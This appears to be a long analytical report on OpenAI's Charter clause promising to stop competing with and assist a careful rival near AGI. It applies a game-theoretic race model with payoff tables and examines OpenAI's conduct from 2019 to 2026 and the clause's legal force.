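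This reading is right about who decides, but a promise can bind someone even when he is the one who judges whether its condition is met. A man who promises to repay a loan when he can afford to may deceive himself about his finances, but he breaks his promise if he admits he has the money and still refuses to pay. Likewise, OpenAI would break its promise if it accepted that a careful rival was about to build AGI first and kept competing anyway. To justify competing, it would have to deny one of these facts, and employees, journalists and regulators could examine the denial. The clause therefore restrains OpenAI most when the facts are plain and hardly at all when they are disputed.

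### The readings applied to five cases

| Case | Means reading | Last-stage reading | Self-judging reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is far ahead and will probably build AGI within two years | Stop and assist | Stop and assist | Stop, unless OpenAI denies plain facts |
| OpenAI and a careful rival are level and close to AGI | One should step aside, but not clearly OpenAI | Probably keep competing | OpenAI chooses |
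| OpenAI is ahead but is the less careful of the two | The purpose favours holding back, but no promise requires it | No limit | No limit |
| A rival is close, but OpenAI declines to call it value-aligned | OpenAI owes a reason tied to the mission | Depends on OpenAI's judgement | Keep competing |
| A careful rival is about three years from AGI | The purpose favours preparing, but no promise requires it | No limit yet | No limit |

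The readings lead to nearly the same conclusion when a careful rival is far ahead. This is the case OpenAI described, and even a reluctant board would struggle to explain why the clause did not apply.

When two laboratories are level, it is unclear whether the words "before we do" apply. On the means reading, one laboratory should still give way, because two level competitors have the least time to spare for precautions. But that reasoning applies equally to both, so it does not show that OpenAI should be the one to give way. Askell and colleagues cite the clause as an example of a step companies might take because close frontrunners make a race to the bottom on safety harder to prevent. OpenAI's motive matches that description, but the clause's wording better suits a rival that is already clearly ahead.

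OpenAI's promise does not apply when OpenAI leads but takes less care than its rival, because the clause takes effect only if another project comes close to AGI first. OpenAI set a safety condition for the other project but made no promise about what it would do if it were itself the more dangerous one. Elsewhere in the Charter, it commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, but not to slowing down until that research is finished.

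OpenAI has held back while near the frontier, but for reasons other than the clause. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, saying this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. OpenAI was responding to its own failures, so it would have had the same reason to pause without any rivals.

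On the means reading, OpenAI needs a reason related to the mission to decline to call a close rival value-aligned, for example that the rival would use AGI to concentrate power. The reason also must not disqualify OpenAI itself. On the self-judging reading, OpenAI needs no reason. A refusal would at least be awkward in late 2026, since NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI was urging developers to work together on common safety standards. OpenAI could hardly propose shared standards to a rival and then dismiss it as careless, though it could still object to the rival's values.

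The clause does not cover a careful rival three years from AGI either. Suppose the rival has an even chance of building AGI within three years, and the same chance each year. Its chance within two years is then about 37%, well short of OpenAI's example. OpenAI could still treat 37% as close enough, but it has not promised to. Nor has it promised to prepare in the year before the clause applies by slowing its spending or talking to the rival. Yet the contracts it signs and the training runs it starts in that year will largely determine how intense the race is when the clause does apply.

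### How a promise to step aside could make a race safer

A laboratory cuts corners on safety partly because it fears being overtaken. That fear weakens if its closest competitor credibly promises to stop competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model for calculating the effect.

In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team that builds a successful AI gets 1. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

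Suppose that a leading laboratory has a capability of 1.0, OpenAI has 0.6, and each knows the other's level. Enmity is 0.8, so each values the other's success at 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, its score, which is capability minus safety, would be 0.1. OpenAI could beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, and winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. OpenAI would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay in front.

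The cutting stops when the leader's safety level reaches 0.5. OpenAI could then win only by going below 0.1, which would be worth less than 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so OpenAI gains nothing by undercutting again. Armstrong and colleagues' general result for this case is that the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, so the leader still wins but with an even chance of disaster.

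Armstrong and colleagues did not include promises in their model, but one is easy to add. If OpenAI promises to step aside and the leader believes it, nobody is left to undercut the leader, which can then choose complete safety and expect a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. OpenAI also gains by giving up a race it was going to lose, since its payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The table adds two ways the arrangement can fail.

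| Situation | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | OpenAI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The leader believes the promise and OpenAI keeps it | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| The leader believes the promise and OpenAI breaks it | Just under 0.6 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI keeps the promise, but a third laboratory with a capability of 0.55 keeps racing | 0.56 | 44% | 0.56 | 0.11 |

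The result depends on how much the runner-up minds losing. Without a promise, the leader's safety level would be 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.4 at an enmity of 1. In the Charter, OpenAI is willing to count another's success as its own, which in the model amounts to an enmity of zero towards a careful project it is helping. A runner-up that truly felt that way would have no reason to undercut the leader, with or without a promise.

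OpenAI's conduct suggests a higher figure for how much it minds losing. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) argues that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic has produced something like a race towards ever more powerful models. Since outsiders cannot observe how much a company minds losing, a company in the lead has to judge OpenAI by what it promises and does.

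In the model, a leader with no lead at all has a safety level of zero, and disaster is certain. A promise would therefore help most when laboratories are level, but that is also when OpenAI's wording is least clear. If two level laboratories agreed to draw lots and the loser stepped aside, each would expect a payoff of 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2, instead of 0. Such an agreement between competitors would carry the antitrust risks of any bargain to restrict output.

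These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. The model reduces a company to one capability score and treats disaster as equally bad for everybody. It leaves out time, customers and regulators, and assumes that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell and colleagues caution that late entrants often do better than pioneers, in which case companies would have less reason to cut safety.

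### What happens if the leader doubts the promise

OpenAI would have a strong reason to break its promise once the leader relied on it. A leader that chose complete safety would have a score of 0, and OpenAI could win with a safety level just under 0.6. That would triple OpenAI's payoff, from 0.2 to 0.6, and leave the leader with 0.12. A leader that expects this will not rely on the promise merely because OpenAI has published it.

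Askell and colleagues give a general test for when a company should cooperate, meaning that it keeps up its investment in responsible development. It compares what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from cutting corners, weighted by the probability *p* that the other company will cooperate too. In the example, the leader gets 1 from complete safety if OpenAI keeps its promise and 0.12 if OpenAI breaks it. A safety level of 0.5 gives the leader 0.5 either way. Complete safety is therefore the better choice when

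*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.12 > 0.5,

which holds when *p* is above about 43%. If the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI will keep its word, it expects only 0.38 from complete safety and chooses 0.5, exactly as if OpenAI had promised nothing.

Belief alone does not remove the danger either. If the leader correctly estimates a 60% chance that OpenAI will keep its promise, the leader chooses complete safety, but OpenAI breaks the promise in four cases out of ten and wins with a safety level of 0.6. The overall risk of disaster is 16%, which is much lower than 50%, but all of it comes from the cases where OpenAI breaks its promise.

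OpenAI has given its competitors reasons to doubt its promise to assist them. In April 2026 it told investors that its early investment in computing power gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). When it raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors to stop backing four competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The Information attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the request, one of whom said that investors were under no contractual obligation to comply. Neither act broke the Charter, since no rival had met its condition for assistance. But asking investors not to fund laboratories that OpenAI might one day have to assist makes it harder for those laboratories to rely on its help.

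The September pause is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, which Askell and colleagues call unreciprocated cooperation. They expect trust to build or decay in cycles as each company responds to what the other has visibly done. But the pause followed OpenAI's own security failures, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI treats internal dangers than of whether it would give way to a competitor.

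Askell and colleagues also note that cooperation is easier when companies deal with one another repeatedly, because each can build a reputation and punish a betrayal later. If progress became very fast near the end, the race would be more like a single encounter. This counts against the last-stage reading as a strategy, because a promise that applies only in the final two years would bind OpenAI when it had the most to gain from breaking it and its competitors had the least time to retaliate. For competitors to believe the promise then, OpenAI would have to show restraint in earlier years, when the last-stage reading doesn't require it.

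### What happens if other laboratories keep racing

When OpenAI steps aside, the leader's margin becomes its distance from the next laboratory still competing, so a promise from the runner-up widens the margin only by the distance between second and third place. In the example, a third laboratory with a capability of 0.55 leaves the leader only 0.45 ahead. The leader's safety level is then 0.45 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 it would have chosen without any promise. If the third laboratory's capability were 0.2 or lower, the leader could choose complete safety.

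In autumn 2026, the effect of an OpenAI withdrawal would have depended on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, it would have widened Anthropic's lead from one point to eight. On Arena's ranking, it would have changed nothing, because OpenAI was outside the top ten and other companies held the top places. If OpenAI had been in the lead, its promise would also have had no effect, because the promise that matters then is the runner-up's.

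In the model, assisting the leader can make the race safer in a way that stopping alone cannot, because a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. If OpenAI's researchers and computing power raise the leader's capability by 0.2, its margin over the third laboratory grows to 0.65 and its safety level to about 0.81. The model leaves out timing, however, so it does not capture the risk that the same help would bring AGI sooner.

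Applying the clause also requires good information about who is ahead, which Armstrong and colleagues found can be dangerous. If two teams' capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is still 0.8, the risk of disaster under their formulas is about 38% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 59% when both teams know both capabilities. A laboratory that learns a competitor is just behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's would therefore help only if the laboratory that was behind then stepped aside.

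On 30 November, OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed the measure as a basis for common safety thresholds. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify them. For now, the figures are too weak to show that a rival has met the clause's condition.

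### Whether the mission can require OpenAI not to compete

Some of OpenAI's critics see the clause as more than an exception for late-stage AGI development. Not For Private Gain argues that it highlights the difference between building AGI and ensuring that somebody builds it safely and for everyone's benefit. Because OpenAI's mission is the second, the group writes that in some circumstances "the mission might require" not competing.

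OpenAI's statements about leadership count against a broad version of this view. If OpenAI left the frontier with no other project to assist, it would have little left but policy and safety advocacy, which it says "alone would be insufficient". A general duty to abstain whenever racing looked risky would also largely defeat its stated aim of leading in the areas closest to its mission.

But the word "alone" narrows the objection. A laboratory that gives the leading project its researchers, methods and computing power is doing more than advocacy, so the cutting-edge sentence is not an argument against stopping when there is a careful project to help. And if OpenAI's presence at the frontier were making AGI more dangerous, the reason for staying there would no longer apply.

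Not For Private Gain is therefore right about the case where a careful rival is far ahead, because there OpenAI has promised to do what the group thinks the mission may require. If OpenAI is ahead and less careful, the mission might still require it to hold back, but a director would have to argue this from the mission itself and from evidence of harm. Managers could reply with the full argument for staying at the frontier, and the Charter provides no test for deciding between the two positions.

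OpenAI has conceded that it should not stay at the frontier under all circumstances. In its statement of 30 November, NDTV Profit reports, it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. This limit differs from the clause because it depends on whether people can control the AI. It would apply even if OpenAI were in the lead, but it would not make OpenAI give way to a better-placed rival.

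### Which decisions a board could use the clause for

A board could use the clause to limit the argument for staying at the frontier in one kind of decision: whether to start or continue a major training programme when a particular careful laboratory is close to AGI and clearly ahead. The clause gives directors a condition under which that argument stops applying, which the argument itself lacks. They would need to settle in advance who estimates the rival's chances and what counts as careful. If they waited until a rival was close, the people making the estimate would also be those with the most to lose from it.

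The clause also matters for contracts that OpenAI signs years before it might have to stop competing, because a board that means to keep a promise should avoid making it impossible to keep. A director could therefore object to an exclusive licence that stopped OpenAI from sharing its models, to computing contracts it could not transfer, or to debts it could repay only by continuing to compete. This is probably the clause's most practical use, since it applies before any rival is close to AGI and does not require anyone to forecast AGI.

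If managers ask for money by arguing that a careful rival will otherwise build AGI first, directors can reply that OpenAI accepted that outcome in the Charter. This reply will seldom settle the request, because managers can instead point to a less careful competitor, customer demand or the danger of a single dominant company.

The clause does not help decide how much to raise, when to release a model or how fast to train while OpenAI leads. The 2025 agreements provide a separate check on releases, since the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model. To address pace, OpenAI proposed in November that developers must show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

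Most of the people who would have to invoke the clause also have reasons not to. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Invoking the clause would also cost the Foundation money. Besides its shares in the PBC, it holds a warrant that will give it more if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. Stopping would reduce the chance of receiving those extra shares more than almost any other decision.

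Directors who wanted a limit on ordinary growth would have to write one themselves, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it capped its investors' returns.

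## What OpenAI has said and done about the clause since 2018

Directors can use the clause only if OpenAI still regards it as a promise. OpenAI would show that it does by repeating the clause when it explains its rules, avoiding contracts that would stop it from keeping the promise, and consulting the clause when making relevant decisions. It restated the clause in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to publish the Charter that contains it. The evidence about its contracts and decisions is weaker, because most of it comes from private notes, court testimony and press reports.

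### The Microsoft investment of 2019

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led safety work at OpenAI when Microsoft negotiated its first investment in 2019. The New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of notes he took there for an investigation of OpenAI. Tech Brew, summarising the investigation, reports that Amodei had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter and made it his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any such merger.

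The clause does not require a merger, so even with the veto OpenAI could have stopped competing or helped a rival under an ordinary contract. But in March 2019 OpenAI said publicly that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation. If Amodei's notes are accurate, that same year it gave an investor the power to prevent such a merger.

Amodei says he was pressing for the clause at the time. If so, OpenAI's negotiators probably did not grant the veto as a routine term without thinking of the clause, although an investor putting in $1 billion would normally want a say over mergers.

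Amodei wrote the notes before he had a rival company to promote, which makes them more credible than a later recollection. But he was taking one side in an internal argument, and Tech Brew includes no response from OpenAI or Microsoft about the veto. The contract would show whether the veto existed and whether it covered only mergers or also transfers of staff and technology.

### The restatement of February 2023

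In February 2023, OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed three features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome: the clause, the cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI treated the clause as a commitment, because it offered the clause to the public as a reason to trust the company.

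OpenAI's summary of the clause differs from the original. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a project and start assisting it. In the essay, it describes a clause about assisting other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them" in the late stage of development. The new wording might limit the help to safety work, but it covers more organisations because it leaves out the conditions that the other project must share OpenAI's values and come close to AGI first.

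OpenAI also described AGI in the essay as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that description without meeting the Charter's definition, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and the reverse is also possible. OpenAI was summarising the clause in a sentence, so these differences probably do not amount to an amendment, but they left rivals with two versions of the promise.

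OpenAI proposed another remedy for a dangerous race in the same essay. It expected that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced of them might at some point have to agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grew. In 2023, OpenAI presented slowing down together as compatible with giving way to a rival. In its 2026 statements, it develops the idea of a coordinated slowdown much further but leaves out giving way to a rival.

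### The merger talks of November 2023

Nine months after the essay, OpenAI's directors fired Altman. The Information reported soon afterwards that they had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. A person with direct knowledge told the publication that the approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job.

That report rested on one unnamed person, but Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the talks, later described them under oath in a deposition. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that he said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's case, he confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and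 take over its leadership. He told the court that he was "not excited" about the idea, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

Who proposed the merger is in dispute. Sutskever testified that Helen Toner suggested it and that other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Toner publicly contradicted him after the deposition came out, according to Marketing AI Institute. The dispute concerns the directors' motives, which matter more here than whether the meeting took place.

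The talks with Anthropic were probably not an attempt to carry out the clause. The reported motive was to find a new chief executive. The clause would have required the directors to judge that Anthropic was close to AGI and likely to get there before OpenAI, and CNA's account of the testimony contains no such judgement. A director could have accepted Anthropic's leadership out of caring more about AGI going well than about OpenAI building it, or out of needing an experienced chief executive within days.

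The talks show that a merger would have been difficult even with willing directors. Sutskever said they ended because of "practical obstacles", and Marketing AI Institute suggests these probably involved the complex agreements each company had with its investors. If the reported 2019 veto was still in force, Microsoft could have blocked the merger by itself. OpenAI's staff and investors might be more willing to merge if a rival were about to build AGI, but the same contracts would apply.

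Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. So OpenAI lost directors who had been willing to consider handing its leadership to a rival.

### The restructuring plan of December 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap on investors' returns and end the nonprofit's supervision of the business. The cap and the supervision were two of the three safeguards it had listed in 2023. The post announcing the plan did not mention the third safeguard, the clause.

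Not For Private Gain's *November update* compares OpenAI's commitments before the plan, under the plan and after the final settlement. Its entry for the clause under the plan is "No by default", which presumably means that the promise would not have bound the new company unless somebody added it. This is the campaigners' interpretation, but it fits OpenAI's proposed structure, in which the nonprofit that made the promise would no longer have controlled the laboratory.

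The omission matters more than it normally would in a post about raising capital, because OpenAI was asking the public to accept the loss of two safeguards without explaining what would happen to the third. The omission does not prove that OpenAI had decided to abandon the clause. The company may not have considered it.

The clause returned in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed with the California Department of Justice that the PBC would publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's comparison lists the clause as restored, along with the rest of the Charter, but lists the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it as removed by the plan and not restored by the settlement. OpenAI made the agreement when it needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, so the agreement is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own priorities than the 2023 essay, which it published without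 any known pressure to mention the clause.

### The five principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, naming democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the principles that guide OpenAI's work. The document is about twice as long as the Charter. It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but treats AGI, competition and cooperation differently.

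| Subject | The Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Defines the term and uses it 12 times | Uses the term twice, without a definition |
| Main danger from other developers | A late race that leaves no time for precautions | A handful of companies controlling superintelligence |
| Response to that danger | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible |
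| Cooperation | Work with research and policy institutions and share safety research | Work with companies and governments on new risks, and sometimes with "other AGI efforts" before going further |
| Spending | Expects to need substantial resources | Defends buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small |
| Future changes | Will guide OpenAI throughout the development of AGI | OpenAI will update its positions and be open about when, how and why |

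The change in how Altman wrote about AGI helps explain why the clause would not fit in the new text. The clause only makes sense if building AGI is a recognisable event, because it applies when another project comes close to AGI "before we do". Altman instead described a society that adjusts to each successive level of AI capability, which implies that there is no point at which one developer has won.

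Altman's five principles also omit the Charter's concern about a race. He worries that a few companies will hold too much power, and he proposes giving users wide access to powerful AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he did not propose a market of many competing providers as the alternative. If the goal is wide access, OpenAI has little reason to help a rival that would not make its systems equally available. Wide access is also expensive to provide, so this goal supports further spending on computing power, as the Charter's cutting-edge claim does.

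Some journalists concluded that the new text replaced the old one. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, describes Altman as rewriting the company's principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new position on competition a "180-degree shift" and claims that OpenAI implicitly puts competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 partly supports this view, since it names Altman's five principles as its guide. So do insiders quoted in The New Yorker's investigation, who, according to Tech Brew, allege that the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

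The only example Altman gave of a trade-off was that OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment, meaning freedom for its users, in exchange for more resilience against risks, which would make OpenAI more cautious. Index.vn's claim about competitiveness goes too far, because Altman did not write that OpenAI would put competing first.

The other view is that the Charter and the principles both apply, because Altman did not mention the Charter and so did not withdraw it. OpenAI still had the full text on its website in June 2026, including the sentence that the Charter "will guide us" throughout AGI's development, and its agreement with California requires the PBC to publish the Charter. Altman also promised in the principles to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and silently cancelling the clause in the same document would have broken that promise.

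That argument shows only that OpenAI should have explained itself. Altman did explain one other change of mind, writing that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry had turned out to be misplaced. He did not say the same of the worry about a late-stage race, or give any other reason for leaving out the clause.

The clause therefore remains a published commitment, but OpenAI's leaders no longer include it when they list the principles they work by, and the April text doesn't mention the promise to stop competing. OpenAI could end the doubt with one sentence confirming or withdrawing the clause, and critics have good reason to ask for one because OpenAI has promised to be transparent.

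### The pause and the pacing statement of September 2026

OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 is the closest it has come to stopping on its own. The pause has little in common with the clause beyond a willingness to act first, because OpenAI was responding to its own security incidents. It did not offer its idle computing power to anyone, and it released a new flagship model in November. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but press accounts give no figure. The claim is plausible because a laboratory that stops training loses time, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI lost days or months of progress.

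OpenAI used this experience to argue for common rules. Acting alone had put it at a disadvantage, and it concluded that shared standards should protect careful laboratories from this, The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had accepted a much larger disadvantage in advance, without asking any other laboratory to do the same.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called on the industry to pace development, Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The Charter contains a similar concern about racing, but pacing would not require any laboratory to stop competing.

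He also said that before a large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, OpenAI already writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the run will be safe enough. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Having to write a safety case can delay OpenAI's training even if OpenAI is far ahead, which the clause cannot do. But it would not stop OpenAI from racing a careful rival as long as each run had an adequate safety case.

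In the same statement, Altman warned of losing control of the future to AI and of too much concentration of power. He gave "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example of the second danger, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. OpenAI had already written in *Built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one in which power is broadly distributed.

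In 2018 OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling undue concentrations of power, and saw no conflict between that promise and helping a single leading project. The condition that the project be "value-aligned" reconciled the two promises, because a project that shared OpenAI's values would not misuse its position. Altman's 2026 warning covers any laboratory with too much power, whatever its intentions. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes him as worried that one person or company could impose its worldview on everyone else, which even a company with sincere and generous values might do.

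Altman's warning about concentration is the best reason OpenAI has given for not helping a rival win, although he did not connect it to the clause. The warning applies equally to OpenAI, since a laboratory that feared concentration would also have to avoid pulling far ahead itself. Altman said the industry has to follow a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers, but he did not say when OpenAI's own lead would become too large.

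### The shared limits proposed on 30 November 2026

In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI turned the idea of pacing into a proposal for limits on superintelligence and safeguards at each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. OpenAI still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In April Altman had proposed spreading power by giving people access to AI, and by November OpenAI was also relying on competition between laboratories.

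OpenAI's support for a shared limit on the speed of AI development is not evidence that it would honour the clause. Under such a limit, every laboratory would slow down but keep its place, and OpenAI would keep its products, investors and researchers. The clause would require OpenAI to stop competing and help the leader, which would give up nothing.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrates the practical difference. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.0 and OpenAI has 0.6, each company's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If every laboratory obeys a minimum safety level of 0.3, OpenAI's highest possible score is 0.3, so the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.7 and still win. With a minimum slightly above 0.6, OpenAI's score can't reach zero, so the leader can choose complete safety and still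 win.

The table gives the approximate risk of disaster under each arrangement. It also covers a case in which a third laboratory has a capability of 0.55, and one in which OpenAI and the leader are equally capable.

| Arrangement | OpenAI well behind | OpenAI well behind, third laboratory racing | OpenAI level with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All obey a minimum of 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
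| All obey a minimum slightly above 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Only OpenAI acts, by stepping aside | 0% | 44% | 0% |

A shared minimum works better when several laboratories are racing, because it restrains all of them. This is a strong argument for OpenAI's change of approach, since Google would have stayed in the race if OpenAI had withdrawn in autumn 2026.

Stepping aside works better than a shared safety minimum when OpenAI and the leading lab are tied and no other lab is close. Under a shared minimum, both labs will cut their precautions down to it, so their safety depends on how strict it is. If one lab withdraws instead, the other no longer has a close rival to race.

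A shared minimum helps only if the laboratories obey it, since a laboratory that secretly went below it could win the race. Outsiders would need to check what happens inside each company, and for now they cannot verify the perplexity figures that OpenAI proposes to use for its thresholds. Stepping aside needs no agreement between laboratories and is easier to observe, because customers would notice if OpenAI withdrew its products and it would be hard to hide the departure of its research staff.

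A shared limit and the clause are compatible because they apply at different times, and OpenAI's 2023 essay included both. A shared limit would give laboratories time for precautions before each threshold, but they could still race to be first to meet the requirements for the next one. A careful rival might then be close to building AGI while OpenAI was some way behind. The shared standards proposed in November would not require OpenAI to help that rival, so the 2018 clause is still OpenAI's only published promise for that situation.

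## What legal force the Charter has

The stop-and-assist clause is still on OpenAI's website, but a company can usually drop a promise that it has only posted online. OpenAI must legally keep this one only if a binding document requires it. The strongest candidate is the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which contains the mission but not the clause. The other candidates are the operating agreement of the former capped-profit company, the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, and the PBC's certificate.

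### The Foundation's certificate of incorporation

A corporation cannot lawfully act against its certificate. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers. In April 2025, *Not For Private Gain* made this argument against OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. The Foundation's directors also have a duty of obedience, which requires them to keep to the charity's stated purpose. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) restates this duty. Under paragraph 5 the directors "shall" act in support of the mission, and under paragraph 6 they must ensure that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose in accordance with the certificate.

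These duties protect only the mission. To prove that the directors had breached them by letting the PBC keep racing, a critic would have to show that racing could not reasonably serve the mission. That would be difficult even if a careful rival had an 80% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had 10%. The directors could answer that no single laboratory should control AGI, which is close to what Altman argued in 2026. Courts generally defer to directors who make such judgements honestly and on good information. Directors who ignored the mission would breach the duty of obedience, but those who had an unusual view of how to serve it probably would not.

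The Charter might still affect how a court reads the mission. The mission depends on the term AGI, and OpenAI (2025) used the Charter's definition of it in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. If the Charter is good evidence of what AGI means, it is also good evidence that OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping somebody else, since both points are in the same passage. Directors who wanted to stop competing could then show that stopping was within the Foundation's purpose. This would do much less to force directors to stop if they wanted to continue.

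### The agreement that put the Charter above profit

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI had a rule that named the Charter, printed in a boxed notice at the front of the paperwork that investors and employees signed. One surviving example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company for OpenAI's investors. According to the notice on its cover, the company's "duty to this mission and the principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" will "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The 2019 notice used almost the same words, but assigned the duty to the general partner, which managed the business. Both notices also warned that investors might never see a profit, and that OpenAI could spend all its cash on research without owing them anything.

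In May 2025 Not For Private Gain pointed out that the operating agreement had changed managers' default duties so that the charitable mission came first. It warned that the directors of the planned PBC would have no such duty unless OpenAI wrote one into its certificate.

If OpenAI had decided to honour the stop-and-assist clause in, say, 2024, the operating agreement would have given it a strong answer to any investor who complained. It is less clear whether the agreement obliged OpenAI to honour the clause. "Take precedence" ranks two duties, which matters only when the duties conflict. But that wording presupposes a duty to the Charter's principles, and the promise to stop competing appears under one of them. An investor who had signed the agreement could hardly have argued that the Charter was only a statement of hopes.

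OpenAI gave up this rule in October 2025, when it replaced the company with a public benefit corporation (PBC). The old rule put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit in every decision. The PBC's directors put only the mission ahead of shareholders, and only on safety and security issues.

In its May 2025 announcement of the change, OpenAI said its capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing and assist, though that promise also fits best when one project is pulling away from the rest.

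### What paragraph 4 requires

Five months later, the two attorneys general brought the Charter back into OpenAI's legal arrangements. Under Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, a single sentence, the PBC "will publish" the Charter as it appears on OpenAI's website, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's statement of no objection has a parallel paragraph.

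On a narrow reading, OpenAI only has to display the Charter. The paragraph requires the PBC only to "publish" it, and the words about principles describe the document. The drafters could have written that the PBC "will follow" the Charter, and elsewhere they did commit OpenAI to particular conduct, such as continuing to reduce the risks that AI poses to teenagers. Paragraph 25 also makes the memorandum the whole agreement, so OpenAI could object if anyone tried to add a duty based on outside remarks. In a September 2026 compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed the commitment as one to publish the Charter and marked OpenAI compliant because the page was still up.

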